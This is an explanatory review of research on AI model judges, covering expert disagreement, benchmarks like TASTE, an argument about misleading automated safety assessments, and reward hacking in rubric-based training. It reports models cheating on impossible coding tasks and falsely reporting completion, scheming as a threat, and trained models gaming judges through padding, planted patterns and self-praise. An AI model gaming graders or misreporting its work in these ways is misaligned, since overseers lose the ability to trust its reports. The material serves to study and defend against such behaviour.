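The evidence that experts prefer human writing is stronger for literature reviews. In *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 105 people with experience writing AI papers compared anonymous drafts on topics they knew. AI systems won only 23.0% of the decisive comparisons with human drafts. The ranking from ordinary model judges correlated with the experts' ranking at only 0.467. A judge that used examples of the experts' preferences reached 0.792, so such examples can correct at least part of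 the problem.

When judging fiction, a model may exaggerate a difference that readers barely notice. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) had people and a model rate stories on 11 qualities without knowing who wrote them. The people rated human and AI stories about equally on nine and preferred the AI stories on the other two. The model strongly favoured the AI stories and gave them all perfect scores on several qualities, including originality, so those scores couldn't be used to distinguish one AI story from another.

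Preferring machine-written prose is not always a mistake. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), models imitated well-known authors, and ordinary readers preferred their writing to that of professionally trained writers. Expert readers strongly preferred the human writing at first, but their preference reversed after the researchers trained the models on the authors' books. A judge that chooses the AI version may therefore agree with most readers but disagree with experts, so the developer has to decide whose preference the score should represent.

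Telling a judge to penalise "slop", a common name for low-quality AI writing, may not work. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) found that even capable reasoning models could not reliably identify it. Those models are now over a year old and newer ones may do better, but a developer who adds "avoids AI slop" to a rubric should first check the judge's verdicts against those of human readers.

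## Tasks on which experts disagree

Checking a model judge against human experts is simple when the experts agree. When two experts give opposite verdicts on the same output, the judge's verdict has to contradict one of theirs, and whether that counts as an error depends on why the experts disagree.

Suppose two reviewers of a grant proposal disagree about the criterion "The project is feasible within a year". There are three likely causes:

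- *Misreading.* One reviewer missed the sentence saying that the team has already collected its data. That verdict is wrong, and a second look will probably correct it.
- *A criterion with several reasonable readings.* One reviewer takes "feasible" to mean possible and the other takes it to mean likely. Both verdicts are right until somebody rewrites the criterion.
- *A real difference of view.* The reviewers have read the same text and mean the same thing by "feasible", but one expects recruiting patients to take three months and the other expects ten.

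If a reviewer has misread the proposal, a good judge should give the correct verdict regardless of what that reviewer said. If the criterion is ambiguous, any verdict that fits a reasonable reading should count as correct. If the reviewers really disagree, a judge today can at most be expected to predict how many experts would say yes, although the project's outcome may eventually show who was right. A majority vote of the reviewers treats all three cases alike. It removes some misreadings, but it also accepts only the more popular reading of an ambiguous criterion and treats the minority's view as a mistake.

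### Why one label per item can select the wrong judge

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study *indeterminate* items, for which a rater could consider more than one rating correct. Developers normally make each rater choose one answer, combine the answers into a single label for each item, and pick the judge that matches the labels most often. Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters instead for a *response set* of every answer they find reasonable.

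In a hypothetical example, a developer tests two candidate judges for detecting rudeness on 100 replies from a customer-service chatbot. People would call 60 of the replies polite and 10 rude. They find both answers reasonable for the other 30, but when they have to choose, they give the chatbot the benefit of the doubt and say "polite".

| | 60 polite replies | 30 replies that could be either | 10 rude replies |
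|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Calls all 60 polite | Calls all 30 rude | Calls all 10 rude |
| Judge B | Calls 55 polite, 5 rude | Calls all 30 polite | Calls 5 polite, 5 rude |

The developer picks judge B because it matches 90% of the labels and judge A matches only 70%, even though B made ten real mistakes and A made none. If the developer wants to hide every reply that a customer could reasonably find rude, A makes the right decision on all 100 replies and B on only 60. But if the developer wants to hide only plainly rude replies, A hides 30 too many. In that case, it would help to ask the judge, too, for every answer it finds reasonable.

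An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, separates the sources of variation in a formula:

*O* = *F* (*E* *θ*)

Here *θ* is the share of raters who would settle on each response set after careful reading, *E* describes their mistakes, *F* describes how they choose when they accept more than one answer, and *O* is the distribution of forced answers that the developer sees. Suppose raters make no mistakes, and for a certain reply 10% accept only "rude", 30% accept only "polite" and 60% accept both. If 25% of those who accept both choose "rude", then 25% of all raters will say "rude". Another reply might get the same result because 25% of raters accept only "rude" and the rest accept only "polite". The forced answers are identical, even though 70% of raters would accept "rude" for the first reply and only 25% would for the second.

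In experiments with 11 rating tasks and 8 commercial models, judges selected with forced-choice labels performed as much as 30% worse than judges selected with response sets, though the typical loss may be much smaller. The formula assumes that all raters make mistakes and resolve ambiguity at the same rates. That seems doubtful for a quality like toxicity, which people from different cultures judge differently. An easier remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

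Response sets don't help much when reviewers have real differences of view. If one reviewer is sure that recruitment will take ten months and another is sure that it won't, each will accept only their own answer.

### TASTE

Researchers often disagree in this way when they judge research ideas. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer.

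The team started with 93 proposals by human researchers and had Claude Opus 4.6 work out what questions might have motivated them. Opus then wrote 135 new proposals, three for each of 45 questions, some of which the team had written. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5 and reported their confidence. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question, first alone, then revised their scores after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

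The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other discussion pair. Guessing would match 50% of the time.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues report that agreement rose from 53% to 68% with both discussion and filtering by confidence. Agreement was 49% with discussion alone and 59% with filtering alone. The 68% is based on 65 of the 353 comparisons made after discussion, so it is uncertain by at least 11 points in either direction. However, agreement is always measured against the other pair, so two people who talked each other into the same opinion could not raise it.

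A model sorted the recorded discussions by the cause of disagreement. In 17% of disagreements one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found it confusing, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Another 5% came from uncertainty about how well a proposal answered its question. Substantive differences were more common, with 23% about facts nobody knew yet, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% about how to weigh importance, tractability and novelty. The other 19% had various causes. A stricter rubric could remove some of the disagreements over weighting, but only by imposing fixed weights on the researchers.

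For the benchmark, the team kept pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. In each pair, the proposal which that one researcher preferred counts as the correct answer.

To estimate human performance, the team drew a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the author of the label. The higher score matched the label 77% of the time across the 85 pairs where this check was possible. The two scores often came from different people, one of whom may have marked more harshly, so 77% may be slightly too low. The figure rises to 83% for pairs in which another researcher scored both proposals, but there are only 50 of those.

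Neither figure is the highest score a judge could get. If every pair had a correct answer, and each researcher found it independently with probability *p*, two researchers would agree with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Agreement of 77% corresponds to a *p* of about 0.87, so a judge that was always right would match about 87% of the labels. On the same assumptions, the original 53% agreement means researchers working alone were right about 62% of the time. The researchers' disagreements also cast doubt on whether every pair has a correct answer.

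The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60%. The other models scored about 41% or higher, and none was clearly better than guessing. Each score has a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way, so TASTE can't rank the models, and even Fable 5 is only narrowly above chance. The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is probably real, but the same proposals recur in many of the 92 pairs, so they provide less information than 92 independent pairs would.

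Part of the gap seems to come from models using the wrong criterion. Under the rubric, judges were not supposed to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but models often did when both proposals answered the same one. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as the overall 60%, it got only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a question right. Removing the question from the prompt raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points, or only about three pairs. Fable 5 also improved from 48% to 60% with more time to reason, so its low score may be due as much to how people use it as a judge as to gaps in its knowledge.

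### What selecting for agreement leaves out

The ten researchers scored about 54 proposals each, enough for some 14,000 comparisons, of which TASTE keeps 92. Many of the discarded pairs don't matter, because the two proposals were about equally good and choosing the wrong one would do little harm. But the filter also removes pairs on which researchers were unsure because they couldn't predict an experiment's result. Those are often the decisions a research manager would most like help with, and a model could do very well on TASTE and still be useless for them.

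These pairs are hard to put back. Where agreement is close to 50%, one researcher's preference barely predicts another's, so a judge's score for matching it isn't meaningful. A benchmark could instead score the judge on predicting how a panel would split, which would at least penalise false confidence. It could also use the results of the research once it is finished, but that is slow and tests only proposals that somebody chose to fund.

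Selecting for expert agreement may also favour conventional ideas. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Evans (2026) reports on 6,749 scientists who rated model-generated ideas based on their own papers. The scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own, and cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than whether it was new. A judge that learns what such experts agree on will probably learn these preferences too.

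That tradeoff may be acceptable for some uses. General-purpose model judges agreed only weakly with the scientists, and telling a judge to act as a scientist barely helped. But a fairly small model trained on the scientists' ratings beat the leading models by up to 27% and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers. Weak agreement on fuzzy tasks is therefore partly due to a lack of training on the relevant experts' preferences. TASTE tested putting example preferences in the prompt, with mixed results. Models often used the examples to guess which techniques a particular researcher liked.

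### Professional work and new ideas

Experts also disagree about finished work. In OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, had people from 44 occupations compare a model's work with a human expert's, without saying which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. A verdict *H* is 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if the grader prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement with another verdict *A* is the average of

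1 − |*H* − *A*|

so a tie counts as half right against either preference. Two experts agreed 70.8% of the time by this measure. An automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with experts 65.7% of the time.

Random guessing scores 50%, so the five-point difference means the grader was about three quarters as far above chance as the experts (15.7 points against 20.8). Both agreement rates were highest for weak models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's. A grader could do quite well on those comparisons by always preferring the human's work. The grader's agreement with experts was lower on the output of OpenAI's stronger models, which may be due to self-preference. It also could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 public tasks, for reasons such as needing internet access or a programming language other than Python. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts as the main graders.

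Vague instructions probably don't explain why the experts agreed only 70.8% of the time, since graders rated 89% of the tasks as well specified. Graders also considered style, layout and relevance, on which professionals can differ even when they all understand the task. Software maintainers disagreed similarly when they rejected human-written code that their own projects had accepted.

A model judge can follow people's average ratings and still be unreliable on single items. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had five models interpret what teachers meant in interviews, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. Its scores roughly followed human ratings of the five models but diverged from them on individual excerpts, particularly where the meaning was nuanced or not literal. People rated only 60 interpretations, and the judge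 is an old model. Still, the paper's suggestion to use such judges to rule out poor models, and people for the rest, seems sensible.

*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), tested how well judges assess the novelty of research ideas, using only clear cases, which should be easier. The researchers took papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and counted a paper as novel if most of its reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and its ratings were in the top tenth of its field. The less novel papers met the opposite conditions. A second test replaced the less novel papers with ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated from only the name of a field, on the assumption that these would be less novel than the best human ideas. A computer science professor checked 30 pairs, most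 of which the strongest judge had got wrong, and preferred the human idea every time.

Six model judges were far from perfect even on these clear cases, and small changes to the prompt had large effects. One prompt said that reviewers had found one of two ideas novel and the other not, and asked which was which. Another didn't mention reviewers and just asked which idea was novel. On pairs with an AI-written idea, switching from the first prompt to the second lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 points, to below 50% with ties counted as errors, and changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs. This instability doesn't depend on the labels, because two opposite verdicts on the same pair can't both be right. On pairs of human papers, the same switch lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by only about 7 points, so a developer who tested it only on those pairs would have thought it fairly robust.

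Some of this probably happens because "novel" has several reasonable meanings. One judge initially agreed with reviewers that an idea combining two concepts was novel. After seeing earlier papers on each concept separately, it dismissed the idea as a combination of existing ingredients, though nothing in those papers showed that anyone had combined the two before. The judge had switched to a different standard of novelty, and a rubric could settle the standard by specifying whether new combinations count.

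Giving the judges more context or a larger reasoning budget helped little. Showing them related papers improved accuracy by at most 16 points, and for some models not at all, while reducing the reasoning budget lowered it by at most 7 points. Two systems built to check novelty did worse than the cheapest ordinary prompt and cost up to 32 times as much. When Sternlicht and colleagues used the judges to compare two idea-generating models, changing the prompt shifted the stronger model's share of wins by up to 29 points. Published claims that one system's ideas are more novel than another's are therefore weak evidence unless they hold under several prompts.

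### The argument about misleading safety assessments

These difficulties become more serious if AI systems do research on their own safety. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that such research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if no AI is trying to sabotage it. Their argument from May 2026 runs roughly as follows:

1. Automated safety research has to end in an overall assessment of the next AI system, a probability that it is not *scheming*, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. The probability must be accurate as well as reassuring.
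2. Reaching it involves fuzzy judgements. Developers can't safely give a powerful system the chance to cause serious harm and watch what it does, so they rely on substitutes such as honesty tests. Somebody has to judge how much those reveal, and how to combine many results that may share the same flaw.
3. Human judgement on these questions is systematically flawed. Research will therefore contain errors that nobody detects, and AI agents trained on human feedback will make them too.
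4. Errors in AI-written research are likely to be harder to find than errors in human research.
5. Other sciences correct such errors over time. Here, developers might release a dangerous system before anyone notices the mistake.
6. So AI agents must perform these judgements reliably the first time, and nobody has shown how to train them to do so.

Combined results can seem much more reliable than they are if the studies share an assumption. Suppose ten studies each have a 30% chance of mistakenly clearing a scheming system. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten clear it is less than one in 100,000. But if there is a 5% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption, and would therefore clear any system, the chance that all ten clear a scheming system is at least 5%. Assuming independence would then understate the chance of error by a factor of thousands, even if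 each study is sound on its own terms.

Five arguments support the claim that AI errors will be harder to find. Training on human approval leaves in place the mistakes that reviewers don't notice. AI systems also make mistakes unlike human ones, so reviewers may not look for them. Copies of one model share blind spots, the volume of work may overwhelm reviewers, and some arguments may eventually be too hard for people to follow. These explanations are plausible, but there is little evidence for them so far. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task in 29% of samples. These tests show that models produce misleading work, but Bowkis and colleagues accept that people can currently catch many such errors fairly easily.

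Developers might be able to provide the missing training in two ways. They could train agents on tasks that are easier to check, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope the skill carries over. But they can't confirm that it does unless they can grade the harder task. They could also use *scalable oversight*, which usually means splitting a hard question into parts that people can judge. Some of the parts will still be fuzzy, though, and there is no good method yet for recombining probabilities whose errors are correlated.

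Better human procedures would help too, but Bowkis and colleagues doubt they would be enough. In TASTE, for example, discussions helped produce labels on which researchers agreed more often, but if all ten shared a mistaken belief about future AI systems, models whose answers reflected it would score higher.

### Replies to the argument

Carlsmith is more optimistic because much alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as intended, looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He is especially hopeful about research that experiments and formal methods can check (*Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*). On this view, premise 3 is too sweeping, because a reviewer who can't tell whether a proposed training method will reduce deception can still test the trained model.

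Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to correct ten kinds of alignment failure. For deception, the agents' best method improved safety scores without reducing the model's abilities, and it outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. It also held up in a separate behavioural audit and on a model 4.5 times as large. This is some evidence that the improvement was real, because one that merely exploited the original test would probably have failed at least one of these checks.

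But the audit is also a substitute for observing a powerful system where it could do real harm. The experiment supports Carlsmith's view that people can evaluate a proposed method, but it leaves open how far a good result applies to a much more capable system. Experiments are also better at confirming a problem than at ruling one out. If an AI reviewer points to a flaw in a safety assessment, people can often check it, but if it reports that nothing is missing, they have much less to check. Carlsmith is less hopeful about conceptual questions, so the two sides disagree less about those questions than about how much of the final assessment depends on them.

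Another reply is that human research, the alternative, also has shared assumptions and undetected errors. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, so their case that automation makes matters worse depends heavily on premise 4. Developers could weaken that premise by using models from different companies, keeping some reviewers' judgements out of training, and limiting how much work each reviewer has to read. These measures would not remove assumptions that the whole field shares.

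Premise 4 can also be partly tested. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the records of research projects that finished after the models' training cutoff and checking whether the agents reach the right conclusions. They also suggest having non-specialists review work on tasks that only specialists can grade reliably, as a stand-in for researchers supervising an AI that knows more than they do. If the non-specialists caught the agents' errors about as often as human errors, there would be less reason to expect automation to make safety assessments worse.

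## Training models against a rubric

A judge's mistakes can do more harm when developers use its scores for training. In *reinforcement learning*, a model answers a prompt several times, a grader gives each answer a score called the *reward*, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The grader can be a program that scores an answer 1 if it matches the answer key and 0 otherwise.

A common training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares each answer with the others to the same prompt:

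advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the rest less likely. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. If all eight get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

### Rubric scores as rewards

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the answer key with a rubric. An answer key is then a special case, equivalent to a rubric with one criterion. In one version, the judge marks whether the answer meets each criterion, and a program adds up the weights of the criteria it meets. In the other, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10.

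"Rubrics as Rewards" trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical prompts and about 20,000 science prompts. GPT-4o mini judged the answers against rubrics that larger models had written from reference answers. One prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the rubric requires a recommendation of about 150. It also gives points for explaining why a partial correction is safer, which an answer key containing only "150" could not do.

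The single-rating version did best. Compared with training on a judge's ratings without a rubric, it improved scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. (These are relative gains, not percentage points.) A second experiment, with training prompts from HealthBench itself, compared several kinds of reward:

| What the judge had when rating answers | HealthBench score after training |
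|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Training with only a reference answer produced about two thirds of the largest gain, as did training with a rubric written without a reference answer. However, GPT-4o mini also graded the HealthBench results, so some of the gain may come from answers that exploit its grading errors. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more trustworthy because that benchmark has an answer key.

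In this experiment, the score was 37.2% whether or not the rubrics included criteria describing faults to avoid. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models are bad at predicting which faults will matter.

### Why training finds a judge's errors

A judge that wrongly accepts one answer in a hundred is accurate enough for most comparisons between models. In training, though, the wrongly accepted answers get the same reward as good ones, so the model produces more of them. The judge's accuracy on the model's original answers is then a poor guide to its accuracy on the new ones.

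Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which error a model would exploit first. They used judges that compare an answer with a reference, some of which accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct solution. For each such pattern they calculated

exposure = responses per training step × share that contain the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

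With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 0.3% of them and fools the judge 90% of the time is rewarded about 0.7 times per step. A pattern that appears in 2% and fools the judge only 60% of the time is rewarded about 3.1 times per step, so the model should learn it sooner.

The small model almost never produced these patterns by itself (19 times in 174,760 responses), so it was first taught 14 of them at chosen rates and then trained against seven judges. It exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the pattern with the highest exposure took hold first, while the pattern that the judge accepted most often did so in only 6.

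A more accurate judge was sometimes easier to exploit. On hard problems, the model exploited a judge with 0.979 accuracy in all three runs, but exploited one with 0.933 accuracy in only one of three. The more accurate judge accepted the answer "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other judge. Testing the judges on ordinary answers would not reveal this weakness.

All the exploitation happened on hard problems. Few answers to a hard problem earn a reward, so each one that does has a large advantage within its group. A wrongly accepted answer counted about 2.6 times as much on hard problems as on easy ones. Judges therefore need to be most reliable on the tasks the model usually fails.

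The experiment covers one small model, mathematics with known answers, and patterns that the researchers planted. Newer judges may also resist such crude tricks. Qwen3.8-27B, which Lyu and colleagues checked but did not train against, accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 1.5% of problems. But a rubric judge's errors are usually subtler than accepting a bracket, and a model can write an answer that meets half of a criterion without being taught to.

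### A weak judge and a strong judge

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI measured how much of a model's improvement on rubrics came from errors of this kind. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions and, separately, on science questions. In each field, they trained it once with a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, and once with a strong one, gpt-oss-120b.

A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but had no influence on the training. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both fields.

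Every 25 training steps, the researchers tested the model on 300 questions per field and looked for criteria that the training judge now marked as met but had not at the previous test. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject. If the newly credited criteria are worth 40 points and the panel unanimously rejects 26 points' worth, the rate is 65%.

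| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

A judge that makes random errors will wrongly credit some new criteria at every test, even if the model has learned nothing from those errors. The rise under the weak judge is therefore better evidence of exploitation than the level of either rate. The weak judge's scores also kept climbing after the panel's had levelled off. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar rise of about 25 points in medicine.

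The panel can be wrong too. Its members scored a macro-F1 of 79 to 81 against about 3,200 verdicts from human experts in each field, and the strong judge scored 80. Some of the criteria that the panel rejected under the strong judge may therefore have been met. The weak judge scored only a few points lower, with 76 in medicine and 75 in science, so a modest difference between judges on a static test can accompany a large difference in training results.

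HealthBench serves as an outside check because it has its own rubrics and grader. The model scored 21.4% on it before training. With the weak judge, the score rose to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, still well above where it started. With the strong judge, it reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%.

The researchers had a language model explain each wrongly credited criterion and then sorted the 53,447 cases into three kinds. The examples here are invented and concern a parent's question about a child's fever.

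| Judge failure | Share | Criterion | Answer that wrongly passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | 36% | "Gives the dose and the maximum number of doses a day" | Gives only the dose |
| Treats something implied as stated | 35% | "States that aspirin is dangerous for children" | Recommends paracetamol and never mentions aspirin |
| Matches the topic or a related idea instead of the exact claim | 29% | "Says that a feverish baby under three months needs a doctor at once" | Says that parents should watch young babies closely |

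The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of the three kinds were nearly the same for both. Splitting compound criteria before training should remove many errors of the first kind. The other two kinds are harder to prevent by rewriting the rubric, because the criteria in the examples are already clear.

### When the rubric rewards the wrong thing

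A judge can also apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare answers to 500 questions from the original medical model and the one trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
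|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a list of symptoms, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. Adding another symptom might therefore earn a point and would rarely lose one. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The researchers did not train on rebalanced rubrics, so they have shown only a correlation.

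The evidence that the trained answers are worse depends on how reliable the rubric-free judges are. Many model judges favor longer answers, so that bias is unlikely to explain why these judges preferred the shorter ones. All three judges also agreed that completeness had improved and that factual correctness, conciseness and relevance had declined.

However, the judges were given definitions of five qualities and instructed to mark down padding and count false claims, with the lowest mark for five or more. A long answer can therefore get a lower mark for correctness than a short one with the same proportion of false claims. This may well have happened. When the researchers compared answers to the same question during training, those that met more inclusion criteria tended to contain more false claims, but not a higher proportion of them.

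The result was also much closer when training had lengthened the answers less. On HealthBench's questions, the trained model's answers were about 1.7 times as long as the original's, compared with nearly three times as long in the main test. The overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, and the rubric-free judges preferred the original on about 57% of the questions for which both methods produced a winner.

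These results are good evidence that the rubrics failed to discourage padding, since character counts don't depend on a judge, but weaker evidence that the medical advice became less accurate per claim. Some patients might also prefer a longer answer that covers more possibilities. The study did not have physicians compare the answers without a rubric, which could have tested both points.

### Planting a bias in the judge

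In ordinary training it is hard to tell which of a judge's biases a model is exploiting, or when it started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added a known bias to an ordinary judge:

reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 if the answer has a certain feature

The experiments covered four features: particular words, phrases of blessing, praise of the answer itself, and a fixed format. For each feature, Qwen3-4B was trained separately on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. In six of the eight combinations, the model learned to produce the feature while the ordinary score stalled or fell. The table shows the training step at which this began.

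| Feature | HealthBench | VerInstruct |
|---|---|---|
| Blessings | 68 | Never |
| Particular words | 91 | 116 |
| Fixed format | Never | 301 |
| Self-praise | 460 | 478 |

The model found a feature sooner if it had appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones early in training. Blessings and particular words were about as common in both, while self-praise was clearly more common in bad answers. This pattern comes from only six runs, but it suggests that the biases a model exploits soonest may be the hardest to notice, because the features involved look like part of a good answer.

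The model scored 42.8% on HealthBench before training, 47.4% after training with an unbiased reward, and 36.1% after training with the self-praise bonus. However, several of the biased models showed little or no decline on Arena-Hard, possibly because its model judge has some of the same biases.

### Detecting exploitation during training

Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that looks for the start of exploitation in training records. It is given the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the planted bonus. The agent compares early answers with late ones, guesses what has changed, and narrows down the step when the change began. Its best version found the onset in all six runs and was off by an average of 20 steps. General-purpose coding agents were off by 33 to 70 steps on average, while simpler monitors that read each step in isolation missed three of the six runs.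 Self-praise in a single answer, for example, may look harmless unless it is compared with answers from 300 steps earlier, when it was rare.

Each of those runs contained one planted bias with a large bonus. A real judge has many smaller biases, which may be harder to separate.

Mahmoud and colleagues offer a test that needs no second judge, the *self-internalization gap*. The model writes ten answers to a question with the rubric in its instructions. The researchers then calculate how probable those same answers are to the model with and without the rubric:

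gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

The gap is normally negative, and moves towards zero as the model learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. Across the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The weak judge's score was still rising near the end of training, so it did not indicate when to stop.

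The test shows when a model has stopped learning to follow the rubric, but not whether the rubric is good. If the rubric rewards padding, the answers the model writes with the rubric in view will probably contain padding too, and the gap will shrink as the model learns to pad the answers it writes without the rubric.

Training with the weak judge improved the model's score less than putting the medical rubric in its instructions did. The panel scored the original model 0.25 without the rubric and 0.75 with it, while training raised the score without the rubric to 0.38 at most. The model could already write most of what the rubrics required, but needed to learn which points to include.

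### Changing the rubric at every step

A model learns to game a rubric more easily if the same trick earns a reward every time. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore leaves out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step. It scores all answers to the same prompt with the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable, and always uses the full rubric for testing.

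The idea is to make rewards that depend on a single criterion less reliable. Suppose two answers each lead their group by 4 points, one because of a single 4-point criterion and the other because of four 1-point criteria. If the system drops each criterion with probability *f*, the lead has a variance of

*f* (1 − *f*) × (sum of the squared leads on each criterion)

At *f* = 0.5, both leads shrink to 2 points on average, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. An answer that is better in several ways therefore gets a steadier reward. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition, not as a proven explanation of their results.

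They trained models with GPT-4o mini as the judge and tested them with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs about 20 times as much. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for Qwen3-8B, the largest model. The late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| | Best score | Late score |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| HealthBench-Hard, half the criteria dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |
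| ResearchQA, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| ResearchQA, half the criteria dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout barely changed the best score but made the later decline smaller. Stopping training at the best checkpoint would help much more. On ResearchQA, a set of questions about research, the best checkpoint with the full rubric scored 10 points higher than the average late in training with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful to a developer who can't afford a strong judge to find the best checkpoint. It adds almost no computation, because the training judge still grades each answer only once. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, and each condition was run only once.

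If several criteria cover nearly the same requirement, a model can still earn reward for the same trick after the system drops one of them. When the system drops each criterion independently with probability 0.5, it removes a requirement repeated in three criteria only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together raises this to 50%, and it further improved scores from the stronger judge in both fields and at every model size.

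### Attacking the rubric before training

Another remedy is to look for loopholes before the model can. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a rubric and a system called RubricArmor attacks and repairs it for up to seven rounds:

1. An attacker writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. For instance, an answer might name Paris as the capital of France and place it in Asia.
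2. A separate judge confirms that the defect is real and makes the answer much worse.
3. A repair model revises the rubric to catch it.
4. The system keeps the revision if the bad answer now fails a criterion and a reviewing model finds that the valid criteria are intact.

With these rubrics, a judge picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time on average across nine test sets, compared with 70.1% with unrepaired rubrics and 74.0% with rubrics from the best competing method. Writing an actual bad answer seems to matter, since accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects. The rubrics gained hardly any criteria, so the improvement came from better criteria.

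The researchers then trained three small models on the rubrics, and RubricArmor did best on 13 of 15 measures. The margins were modest. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a comparison of chatbot answers, RubricArmor's length-adjusted win rates were 0.3 to 1.5 points above the best alternative. The researchers call these results indirect evidence against reward hacking. A more direct test would track how the training judge's scores diverge from a stronger judge's, as the dropout study did.

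Some loopholes survive because the model that writes the rubric misunderstands the task. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 169 questions that can't be answered from the supplied evidence. One asks for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, although the evidence contains no prevention trials. A Claude Sonnet model confused this lack of evidence with evidence of no effect and wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for the answer "0.0%". An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that no probability could be calculated scored 36.

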